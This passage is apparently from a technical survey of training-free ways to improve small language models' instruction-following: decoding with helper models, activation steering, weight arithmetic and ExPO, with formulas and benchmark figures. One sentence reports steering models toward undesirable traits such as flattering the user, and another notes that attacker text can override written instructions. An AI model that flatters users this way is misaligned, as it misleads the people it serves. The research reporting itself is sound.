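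The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β gives the helpers more influence. With β = 1, this is the proxy-tuning formula. Suppose the target gives a suitable first token a probability of 30% and the only alternative 70%. The tuned helper gives the suitable token 80% and the untuned helper gives it 40%, so tuning has multiplied its odds by six. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the target's odds by six too, which raises the probability from 30% to 72%. With β = 2, it would rise to about 51%.

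*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2025) uses a small tuned model without adding any probabilities. It builds on the finding that tuning mainly affects a small share of tokens, many of them stylistic. Fei, Razeghi and Singh found that base models' predictions are much less certain at those positions. In their method, the base model writes while its predictions are confident, and the tuned model takes over when they aren't. For example, the tuned model might begin a sentence with "However", and the base model would then continue it. Because the two models exchange text, they can come from different families and don't need a shared vocabulary.

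Fei and colleagues tested three model families and report that a large base model with a tuned helper 7 to 14 times smaller performed about as well as large tuned models, and sometimes better. Gemma-2-27B with help from Llama-2-7B-Chat beat Llama-2-70B-Chat on various tasks. Gemma 2 is newer than Llama 2, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Both methods usually have a small model helping a large one, which is useful to someone who can run a 70B model but not tune it. Someone whose only model has 7 billion parameters would need a tuned helper of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to match the size ratios in the Nudging study. Many small models also have an instruct version from the same developer, so the practical question is whether the model and helper together beat that version.

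### Weak-to-strong search

Weak-to-strong search uses the helpers to choose between pieces of text that the target model has already written. The target model's probabilities don't change, but the search changes which of its continuations survive. It works in four steps:

1. The target model writes several short continuations of the prompt, each a few tokens long.
2. A tuned helper and its untuned version each calculate how probable the text so far is.
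3. The program keeps the texts that the tuned helper finds most probable relative to the untuned one.
4. The target model continues from those texts, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The program returns the one with the highest final score.

The score for a text y after a prompt x is

score = log P(tuned helper)(y | x) − log P(untuned helper)(y | x)

In an illustration by Zhou and colleagues, the target model is writing a film review. After "My wife and I", the continuation "really like the fun story" scores 5.1 and "indeed liked the nice play" scores 4.7, so the program keeps both. It drops "really hate the boring plot" at 0.8 and "indeed found it too long" at 0.4.

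The score is a sum over tokens, so the program can calculate it for an unfinished answer, whereas many reward models score only complete answers. The helpers read text, not the target's probabilities, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary and the target can be a closed model.

Zhou and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta and its version before preference tuning as helpers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

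| Target model | Ordinary decoding | Weak-to-strong search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1% | 13.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 27.2% | 4.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 19.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 37.9% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

These gains can't be compared directly with SDA's larger figure of 64.4%. SDA was compared with the same model left untreated, while weak-to-strong search was compared with a much stronger model. SDA's figure is also a net win rate (wins minus losses), which is twice the margin over 50% that an ordinary win rate would show.

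The helpers' own win rates were only about 10%, so the gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct can't come from copying better answers. The helpers seem to detect some qualities that they can't produce as well themselves. The evidence for any single model is modest. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the gain of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points without a paired analysis. All five models improved, but they used the same prompts and helpers, so the results aren't five independent confirmations.

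Zhou and colleagues also tried much smaller helpers. They tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to write positive film reviews or good summaries, then used it to steer models including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report that the search worked at least as well as existing methods on these narrow tasks, but this doesn't show that a helper of that size could improve general instruction-following.

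### Alignment-aware decoding

A decoding method can also use an earlier version of the same model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, starts from a fine-tuned model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, presents a method that compares the model after DPO with the model before it. The later version gives improved tokens a higher probability than the earlier version does.

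The method tries to remove habits that survive preference tuning. Suppose the earlier model makes a worse answer ten times as likely as a better one, and DPO makes the better answer four times as likely relative to the worse one as before. The worse answer is still 2.5 times as likely. Ordinary decoding will therefore tend to produce it, although the change between the two versions points clearly towards the better answer. The program scores each token v by that change alone:

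A(v) = log P(after DPO)(v) − log P(before DPO)(v)

Choosing the highest score from the whole vocabulary would often produce nonsense, because a tiny increase in a very unlikely token's probability can be a large relative change. The program therefore considers only tokens whose probability after DPO is at least a fraction α of the top token's. The researchers set α to 0.1 in their main tests. This example shows three tokens from a larger vocabulary:

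| Token | Before DPO | After DPO | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | Greedy decoding would choose it |
| Second | 15% | 30% | 2.0 | Alignment-aware decoding chooses it |
| Third | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | Excluded, because 1% is below 0.1 × 50% |

The method needs no further training, but it requires both the preference-tuned model and the checkpoint from before that tuning. It therefore can't be used with a base model alone, and it can be used with an instruct model only if the developer also published the earlier checkpoint or the user did the tuning. For their main tests, the researchers tuned Llama and Qwen3 models on 10% of the available training pairs in each of six preference datasets.

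The table shows how often AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge preferred alignment-aware decoding, for models tuned on two of those datasets. "Greedy" is ordinary greedy decoding after DPO. Emulated fine-tuning here uses two versions of the same model, and the earlier version is also the target.

| Model | Skywork data: against greedy | Skywork data: against emulated fine-tuning | Nectar data: against greedy | Nectar data: against emulated fine-tuning |
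|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73% | 65% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3B | 76% | 73% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 77% | 73% | 76% | 63% |

Here 50% means the method did as well as another decoding method on the same tuned model. The gain is large for both Llama models, but for Qwen it depends on the data, and the 0.6B model did worse with the method after training on Nectar. Reward models gave more favourable results, scoring alignment-aware decoding above greedy decoding in 60% to 99% of comparisons across all four models and six datasets. On four of the datasets, however, the reward model was trained on the same preference data as the model under test, so its scores weren't an independent measure.

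Part of alignment-aware decoding's advantage may come from the light preference tuning in the main tests, which trained only adapters, not the model's own weights. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 3B Llama model, the method's win rate over greedy decoding fell on all six datasets, for example from 86% to 70% on UltraFeedback and from 72% to 61% on Skywork. On HH-RLHF, emulated fine-tuning did better than alignment-aware decoding. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* attributes the narrower gap to the preference signal that full training has already put into the weights.

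Tests on two released models give a better idea of what a user might gain. OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B had received full preference tuning on a large mixture of data, and their earlier checkpoints were available. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding of the preference-tuned models 71.5% of the time at 7B and 75.2% at 13B. It beat emulated fine-tuning 58.1% of the time at 7B and 55.8% at 13B. The paper also reports win rates above 90% over the versions before DPO, but those include the benefit of the developer's preference tuning.

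The AlpacaEval figures appear to be raw win rates, so response length could explain some of the difference. In one published example, the user asks which shop department a smart thermostat belongs in. Greedy decoding gives only the category, while alignment-aware decoding adds a sentence about heating, energy efficiency and convenience. A judge may prefer the added explanation even though the user asked only for a category.

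People also preferred the method, but by a smaller margin than the GPT-4 judge did. In 502 comparisons by 40 raters, using the 3B Llama model trained on Skywork, it beat greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, compared with 76% for that model under GPT-4. If about a quarter of the comparisons were against greedy decoding, the standard error is around 4.4 points, so the human result is only just distinguishable from chance.

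The choice of the weaker model also matters. Reward scores fell on all three datasets when the researchers used a related method called contrastive decoding, which replaced the 8B model's earlier version with a separate 1B or 3B Llama instruct model. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains against a separate reward model. The gains therefore apply mainly to pairing a model's checkpoints from before and after DPO, not to pairing any two models of different quality.

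### How many extra forward passes?

A forward pass is one run of the network on the text so far. Ordinary decoding needs one for each new token, and all of these methods need more. In the table, W is the number of partial answers that weak-to-strong search keeps and K is the number of continuations it tries for each.

| Method | Passes for each token of the answer | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| SDA | Two of the same model | A full draft, at one pass per token, and a call to GPT-4.1 |
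| Proxy-tuning | One of the target and two of the helpers | Both helpers in memory |
| Nudging | One of the base model, plus passes of the helper where it takes over | The helper in memory |
| Weak-to-strong search | W × K of the target | Both helpers score every continuation |
| Alignment-aware decoding | One of each version | Both versions in memory |

SDA needs about three times as many passes as ordinary decoding if its draft and final answer are equally long. Fei and colleagues describe Nudging's overhead as minor, which is plausible if the helper is small and rarely takes over. Weak-to-strong search can require by far the most computation. In the film-review and summary tests, Zhou and colleagues kept four partial answers and tried four continuations of each, so the target model generated 16 tokens for every token in the final answer. It can generate the continuations in parallel, which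 saves time but not computation.

The ETH Zurich researchers found that alignment-aware decoding ran at roughly half the speed of greedy decoding on a single GPU (59% for OLMo-2-7B). Running the two versions of the model on separate GPUs raised this to about 75% of greedy decoding's speed. Alignment-aware decoding beat best-of-two sampling, which takes about as much compute, in 64.6% of comparisons on OLMo-2-7B.

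Memory is often the tighter limit for people who choose small models. SDA runs the same weights twice, so it doesn't need a second model. Steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Zephyr and Zephyr's earlier version requires three models with about 22 billion parameters in total. The same memory could hold a single instruct model much larger than 8B.

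## Does changing a model's internal activations make it follow instructions?

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations doesn't require a second model in memory or extra forward passes. Steering can make small instruct models follow format instructions that aren't in the prompt, and it sometimes makes them follow an instruction more reliably when it is in the prompt. But on its own, a simple steering vector works much worse on average than writing the instruction in the prompt.

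### How to compute a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, the activations for a token form a vector of several thousand numbers. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compare these vectors for matched prompts. One prompt contains only a request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi". The other makes the same request and adds an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They take the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins, and average the difference over many pairs:

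v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

Here xᵢ⁺ is the activation vector with the instruction, xᵢ is the one without it, and N is the number of pairs. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each request. Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives a direction u of length 1. When the model answers a new prompt, the program adds this direction to the activations x at the same layer, with strength c:

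x(new) = x + c · u

For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues choose the strength that brings the activations to their average level on prompts that contain the instruction:

c = z̄ − x · u, where z̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ⁺ · u

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers and there are two pairs of prompts:

| Pair | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
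| First | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (5, 5) | (4, 5) |
| Average | | | (3, 4) |

The average difference has a length of 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The two prompts with the instruction have levels of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so their average, z̄, is 6. A new prompt without the instruction has activations of (2, 1) and a level of 2. The program therefore sets c to 4, which changes the activations to (4.4, 4.2) and raises their level to 6. If the level had already been 6, c would have been zero. The program repeats this calculation at every token.

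Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer by testing several on separate prompts and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. They ruled out layers that made the text unusually predictable, a sign that the model had started to repeat itself. If no layer helped with an instruction, they didn't steer for it.

### Formats, lengths and single words

Stolfo and colleagues tested the instruct versions of Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Their main test used 163 IFEval prompts with format instructions, such as answering in lowercase, JSON, bullet points or a certain language. They used IFEval's loose scoring, which allows small deviations at the start or end of an answer. When the instruction was removed from the prompt, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to roughly 30%. When the instruction was in the prompt,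 they scored between 60% and 90% without steering, and steering clearly helped only two of the four models.

Results vary widely between instructions, and steering works especially well for letter case. Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B followed case instructions more often with steering alone than with the written instruction alone. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports the same for lowercase answers from Gemma 2 9B. The model never wrote entirely in lowercase by default, but did so 80.0% of the time with the written instruction and 95.6% with a steering vector. A vector for JSON produced valid output 97.6% of the time without any instruction, although every answer began with the word "fastjson".

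Steering is much less suitable for instructions whose details change from prompt to prompt. An IFEval prompt may require the answer to end with a particular sentence, and a vector averaged over many such prompts won't encode any one of those sentences. Steering can also be too strong. When Stolfo and colleagues steered a model to write a title in double angle brackets, it sometimes just repeated the bracket.

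Length is easier to control because it varies continuously. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from instructions such as "Be concise" and applied it to Phi-3 Mini at different strengths. In one example, the model had to write a film plot:

| Strength c | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

A strength of 20 also made the model more likely to stay within written limits of one to five sentences. The strength doesn't correspond to a particular number of sentences, so a user would have to find a suitable setting by trial and error.

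To steer a model away from a word, Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it. A vector computed from instructions to avoid the word had made it more likely, presumably because the instructions mention it. Asked to explain a procedure without using the word "step", Phi-3 Mini ended with "By following these steps". With the vector subtracted, it wrote "comprehensive guide" instead.

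### Does steering damage the answers?

IFEval doesn't measure answer quality, so Stolfo and colleagues added a test that does. GPT-4o read each request without its format instruction, wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain, and then used them to grade the answers. When the prompt already contained the instruction, steering slightly lowered the quality score on three of the four models. When it didn't, steering lowered the score somewhat more, about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. Some loss is normal because format constraints often leave less room for content.

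A few answers were much worse. When steered to write in capitals, Phi-3 Mini wrote a numbered list about a film villain and kept repeating the same lines. Another steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen colonies. IFEval can miss such failures, so choosing a layer by its IFEval score may favour steering that is too strong.

### Steering base models

A base model's activations may represent instructions less clearly than those of its instruct version. Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors on the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. The vectors improved compliance at both sizes, whether or not the prompt included the written instruction. On the 2B model, they worked better than vectors computed on the base model itself. Like a chat vector, this method reuses the results of the developer's tuning without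 repeating the tuning.

AlignEZ, which Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, tries to do without an instruct model. It also has a broader goal than obeying one format instruction, which is to make a base model's answers more helpful in general. It works in four steps:

1. For each question in a set, the base model describes how a helpful agent and a malicious agent would answer.
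2. The model answers the question twice, once following each description. The answers are unreliable examples, because the model hasn't learned to follow instructions.
3. A program finds a helpful direction g and a harmful direction h. The helpful direction is the main axis of the helpful answers' activations, which a standard matrix calculation gives. The harmful direction comes from a small classifier, called a probe, trained to separate the two sets of answers.
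4. While the model answers a new question, the program removes the harmful component from the activations and doubles the helpful one.

The last step uses two formulas:

x′ = x − (x · h / h · h) h

x(new) = x′ + (x′ · g / g · g) g

For example, if h is (1, 0) and g is (0, 1), activations of (3, 2) first become (0, 2) and then (0, 4). The method doesn't update the language model, but it does use a tiny trained probe that needs no human labels.

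Adila and colleagues applied AlignEZ to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. GPT-4 compared the answers on the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench parts of just-eval-instruct, the collection Lin and colleagues built to test URIAL. The result is a ratio of two net win rates:

relative improvement = net win rate of AlignEZ over the base model / net win rate of the instruct model over the base model

On average, AlignEZ's net win rate over the base model was 31.6% of the instruct model's. For example, if the instruct model had a net win rate of 50%, AlignEZ would need 15.8% to match that average. This ratio becomes unstable when the instruct model barely beats the base model, and it varied a good deal between models and datasets. AlignEZ didn't help Llama-2-7B on the Vicuna questions, but it sometimes beat the instruct model in other tests.

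AlignEZ also improved models that had already received a little preference tuning. For models tuned on 1% of the preference data, adding AlignEZ gave an average net win rate of 3.0% over the tuned model alone. That fell to 0.9% with 25% of the data, so AlignEZ seems to help little after full tuning. For an untuned model, the URIAL prompt may be better, since it brought Llama-2-7B close to its instruct version on the full just-eval-instruct collection. AlignEZ's 31.6% reduction of the gap looks modest beside that result, although scores and net win rates aren't directly comparable.

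### Steering that switches itself off

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proposes DIRECTER, which steers by increasing the model's attention to the instruction in the prompt, without a steering vector or example prompts. It decides how much to steer at each token, because a strength that is right for one token can be harmful for the next.

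For every token it has processed, the model stores two vectors at each layer, a key and a value. To compute the next token, it multiplies a third vector, the query, by each key to get a score. It then converts the scores to weights and takes the weighted average of the values. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and leaves the values unchanged. Any positive score for those tokens becomes 100 times larger, so those tokens can take nearly all the weight. Factors from 10 to 100,000 gave similar results.

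An intervention this strong needs a safeguard. The program computes the next-token probabilities with and without steering and accepts the steered choice only if the unsteered model also finds it plausible:

P(steered choice) ≥ β · P(unsteered first choice)

Both probabilities come from the unsteered model, and Kang and Kim set β to 0.5. Suppose the unsteered model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 4%. If steering favours the second token, the program accepts it, because 30% is more than half of 50%. If steering favours the third, the program rejects it and tries again with half as many steered layers, keeping those that affect the model most. It repeats this until it accepts a token or has no layers left. If no layers are left, it uses the unsteered probabilities. When the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, steering couldn't change the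 choice, so the program skips steering to save time. The method generated text only about 16% more slowly than ordinary decoding.

Each IFEval score in the table is the average of the prompt-level and instruction-level scores. One of the two prompting methods puts asterisks around the instruction, and the other adds worked examples.

| Model | Untreated | Asterisks | Worked examples | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
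| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 61.3% | 61.4% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.9% | 61.7% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 81.6% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 83.5% |

DIRECTER improved every model, though the 1B model gained only 0.3 points while the others gained 1.9 to 4.3. It beat the better of the two prompting methods on four of the five models, usually by a small margin.

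These scores come from modified prompts. The program has to locate the instruction tokens, so Kang and Kim had GPT-4o mini rewrite the IFEval prompts to put the task first and list the instructions after it. The rewriting lowered the untreated score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 78.3% to 77.5%, so the gain over the original prompts is 3.5 points, not 4.3. When Kang and Kim scaled the keys of random tokens in the prompt instead, the score still rose to 79.2%. Something less specific than emphasising the instruction may therefore account for 1.7 points of the gain, while the emphasis explains the rest.

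The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points is averaged across seven scores for the 8B Llama model. The largest contribution came from a test in which the model solves maths problems and must give the solution in JSON. DIRECTER raised format accuracy from 79.2% to 99.1% and correct answers from 82.7% to 86.9%. Worked examples did about as well on this test, with 98.9% and 87.1%, but they lowered two of the three scores on a test with long documents, while DIRECTER raised all three.

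Kang and Kim's plausibility check seems to matter more than the way DIRECTER steers the model. Two earlier methods that also increase attention to the instruction, PASTA and SpotLight, lowered the 8B model's IFEval score at their recommended settings. On the maths test, they achieved almost perfect formatting but cut the share of correct answers to 48.1% and 38.0%. Adding the plausibility check to both methods recovered much of the loss on IFEval. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of text produced with DIRECTER at 4.40 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.39 for the unsteered model. It also scored DIRECTER as completing the main task in 91.7% of cases, up from 84.8%.

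### Would a prompt do as well?

The main objection to steering is that a user can write the instruction in the prompt instead, without needing access to the activations or searching for the right layer. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares the two directly. It treats a prompt as another way of changing activations and measures the change by running the model on the same answer with and without the instruction. The instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering methods don't reproduce this pattern because they add the same vector everywhere or push every token to the same level.

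Their own method learns how strongly to steer each token from its activations:

x(new) = x + α · max(0, x · w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, w and b determine the strength at each token, and the user sets the overall strength α. Heyman and Vandeputte train z, w and b by gradient descent on answers the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, but the method still requires training, and for these tests it needs a prompt that already works.

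They tested it on IFEval's format and language instructions, using the same four instruct models as Stolfo and colleagues. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. The table lists accuracy, then coherence. The "best learned" column shows the most accurate of eight learned methods for each model. The last column shows results for the written instruction combined with learned, token-by-token steering at a single layer.

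| Model | No instruction or steering | Stolfo and colleagues' vectors | Best learned steering | Written instruction | Written instruction and learned steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% / 92.4 | 29.0% / 86.5 | 69.0% / 85.4 | 72.5% / 84.6 | 89.8% / 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% / 94.3 | 39.1% / 88.8 | 68.7% / 90.6 | 66.8% / 88.6 | 83.2% / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% / 90.5 | 19.8% / 89.8 | 69.2% / 81.1 | 61.8% / 81.5 | 85.5% / 75.5 |
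| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% / 96.6 | 30.8% / 96.1 | 71.9% / 82.3 | 85.7% / 94.8 | 93.1% / 94.6 |

Steering alone beat the written instruction on two of the four models, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, but no single method won on both. Steering won in 3 of the 32 combinations of eight learned methods and four models, so picking the best method after seeing the results makes steering look stronger than it would be for someone who had to choose in advance.

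Part of the gap comes from instructions with a variable detail, such as the number of sections. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded these instructions, one of their methods, which steers at every layer, scored higher than the written instruction on three of the four models. On the fourth, Gemma 2 9B, the method scored 78.1% and the written instruction scored 85.4%.

Learned steering did better on qualities that are harder to specify precisely in an instruction. One test steered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards undesirable traits, such as flattering the user. On all three models, the best of the methods that steer at every layer expressed the traits more strongly than prompting did at the same level of coherence. Another test, AxBench, covers 500 concepts each for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and scores answers from 0 to 2. Learned steering scored 0.871 on the 2B model, where prompting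 scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.075. However, its answers on the 2B model were less relevant to the question than those from prompting.

None of these wins came from vectors computed from average differences, the simple kind that needs no gradient training. These vectors did worse than prompting on all four models in the IFEval test, all three in the trait test and both in AxBench, where they scored only 0.178 and 0.322. The successes with lowercase text are exceptions for particular instructions.

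A better argument for steering is that it can be added to a prompt. In Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun, adding Stolfo and colleagues' vectors to the written instruction raised accuracy on all four models, from 72.5% to 81.7% for Phi-3 Mini but only from 61.8% to 62.5% for Mistral 7B. Learned steering raised accuracy more (see the last column of the table), but it also lowered coherence, by 6 points for Mistral 7B and almost nothing for Gemma 2 9B. A fair test would also include a prompt that emphasises or repeats the instruction. In Kang and Kim's experiments, putting asterisks around the instruction raised the IFEval score by 1.2 points at most and lowered it on all three Qwen models, so emphasis in the prompt doesn't seem to reliably substitute for steering.

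Steering may also work when a prompt loses its effect. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it could help keep models from drifting away from an instruction during a long answer, because the program applies the vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte note that an attacker's text can override a written instruction, and cite research that found steering more robust to attacks. Their own benchmarks include no such attacks, so their results don't show whether a small model steered this way would resist them.

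## Can a model's weights be improved without gradients?

Editing a model's stored weights is a one-off change, unlike steering. Two kinds of edit have produced large gains on small models. The first, weight arithmetic, copies the effect of earlier training from one model to another, and can turn a base model into a fairly good instruct model. In the second, a frontier model inspects a small model's weights, tries out changes and keeps those that work. The best-known success of this second method came mostly from stopping a small model from repeating itself until it reached its length limit.

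### Adding and subtracting weights

Weight arithmetic generalises the chat vector by scaling the difference between an instruct model and its base model before adding it to the target:

θ(new) = θ(target) + α · (θ(instruct) − θ(base))

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α sets how much of the difference to add. The table shows the calculation for two weights.

| | First weight | Second weight |
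|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Its instruct version | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| Difference | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Target model | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| New model, α = 1 | 0.51 | −0.19 |
| New model, α = 0.5 | 0.495 | −0.17 |

Each weight needs a counterpart in the other models, so all three must have the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also requires the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Huang and colleagues combined two models with different vocabularies by leaving out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. The models should also be related, because weights in the same position can have different functions in models trained separately from scratch. The target is therefore usually an updated version of the base model or a copy trained further on new text.

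### Reusing an instruct model's tuning

Cao and colleagues at Meta subtracted the weights of the Llama-3-8B base model from those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added the difference to the newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives scores as percentages, on tests that need no judge or baseline.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | Same model with Llama 3's tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
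|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 32.3 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 27.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 50.0 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 11.3 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 49.7 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 24.8 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 82.1 |

The gains over the base model are very large, but anyone who can use this method already has Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across the study's 12 tests, the new model averages only about one point more than that older instruct model and 6.4 points less than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's headline figure, 95% of the newer instruct model's performance, is for the 70B version, and the same average for the 8B version is 90%. The method transfers the old tuning, so it can't add any improvements Meta made in the next round of tuning.

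Cao and colleagues added the full difference (α = 1). They also tried values of α from 0.5 to 1.5. Scores changed only gradually, and most peaked near 1.

Weight arithmetic is more useful when the target model has no instruct version. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the weight changes from instruction tuning. On 60 questions about the document, the new model scored 76.7% and the ordinary instruct model scored zero, as graded by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with access to the document. The new model did no worse than the ordinary instruct model on IFEval, but it scored lower on HumanEval (60.4% against 69.5%) and on one test of tool use (56.5% against 67.9%).

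Huang and colleagues used chat vectors in the same way on models that they or others had trained further on another language. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 translated questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with its own answers as the baseline, fixed at 10.

| 7B model | English questions | Traditional Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Llama-2-7B trained further on Chinese, then fine-tuned to chat | 1.64 | 6.33 |
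| Llama-2-7B trained further on Chinese, plus chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

The chat vector did slightly better in Chinese than fine-tuning did, and it preserved far more of the model's English. Huang and colleagues don't report the Chinese model's score before either step, so the gain over that model is unknown. The vector also carried over some of Meta's safety tuning. Adding it to a fine-tuned 13B model cut the share of unsafe replies to prompts about insults from 66.0% to 7.5%, as judged by GPT-3.5.

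Adding a vector at full strength can transfer unwanted behavior. After the addition, one Chinese 13B model answered only 65.0% of the questions in Chinese and replied mostly in English to a set of safety prompts. Halving the vector restored the Chinese responses but lowered the GPT-4 score from 7.07 to 4.61. The half-strength vector caused no such loss when the same model had first been fine-tuned to chat. Huang and colleagues leave the choice of strength to future research.

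### Going further in the same direction

The ExPO method, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, needs two versions of one model, from before and after preference tuning. It extends the line between them:

θ(new) = θ(after) + α · (θ(after) − θ(before))

If a weight was 0.50 before preference tuning and 0.53 after it, ExPO with α = 0.3 moves it to 0.539. ExPO combines the models from before and after tuning into a single model, whereas alignment-aware decoding runs both for every token.

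Zheng and colleagues chose ExPO's step size, α, separately for each model from five values between 0.1 and 0.5. For each value, the model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and a reward model scored the answers. ExPO therefore needs a trained reward model to set α, but not afterwards.

ExPO was applied to twelve models, ten of which had 13 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows six of those ten. For AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Preview 1106 was both the judge and the baseline, as is usual for that benchmark. GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench responses.

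| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 3.8% → 5.2% | 4.0% → 4.3% | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 6.7% → 10.6% | 10.0% → 13.6% | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| InternLM2-7B | 20.5% → 28.1% | 18.3% → 22.7% | 7.14 → 7.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% | 8.08 → 8.45 |
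| Tülu-2-DPO-13B | 11.2% → 15.6% | 15.5% → 17.6% | 7.00 → 7.26 |

Across the ten small models, the raw win rate rose by an average of 3.5 points and the length-controlled win rate by 1.9, so controlling for length removes nearly half of the gain. A change of one or two points could be due to chance in any single model, but all twelve models improved on every measure in the table.

ExPO seems to help most after light preference tuning. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Zephyr-7B on different amounts of preference data. ExPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 21.3% for the version trained on 20% of the data, and from 17.3% to 20.2% for the version trained on all of it. Extrapolation can also amplify unwanted behavior learned in training. A version trained on 40% of the data wrote much longer answers even at a small α, and gained only 2.0 points.

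The choice of models for ExPO is fairly restricted. It works when the second model continued training from the first, but the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen hadn't released the earlier versions it needs when Zheng and colleagues ran their tests. Extrapolating from Mistral's base model to its instruct version made answers worse, and extrapolating between two instruct models built on different base models made the resulting model collapse.

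### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

Weight arithmetic copies weight changes from an earlier round of gradient training. In a blog post published on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, described a method that doesn't need that earlier training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a Python environment to analyse and change them, and practice problems from the training sets of two maths tests. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could run the small model up to 50 times to see how it behaved.

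Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, it often repeated the same passages until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra found a direction in the activations linked to this repetition and edited two layers that write to it. Syed (2026), an independent researcher, worked out the change in *A Bias in Disguise* by comparing the published weights with the originals. For each edited column w of weights, it is

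w(new) = w − 6 · (u · w) · u

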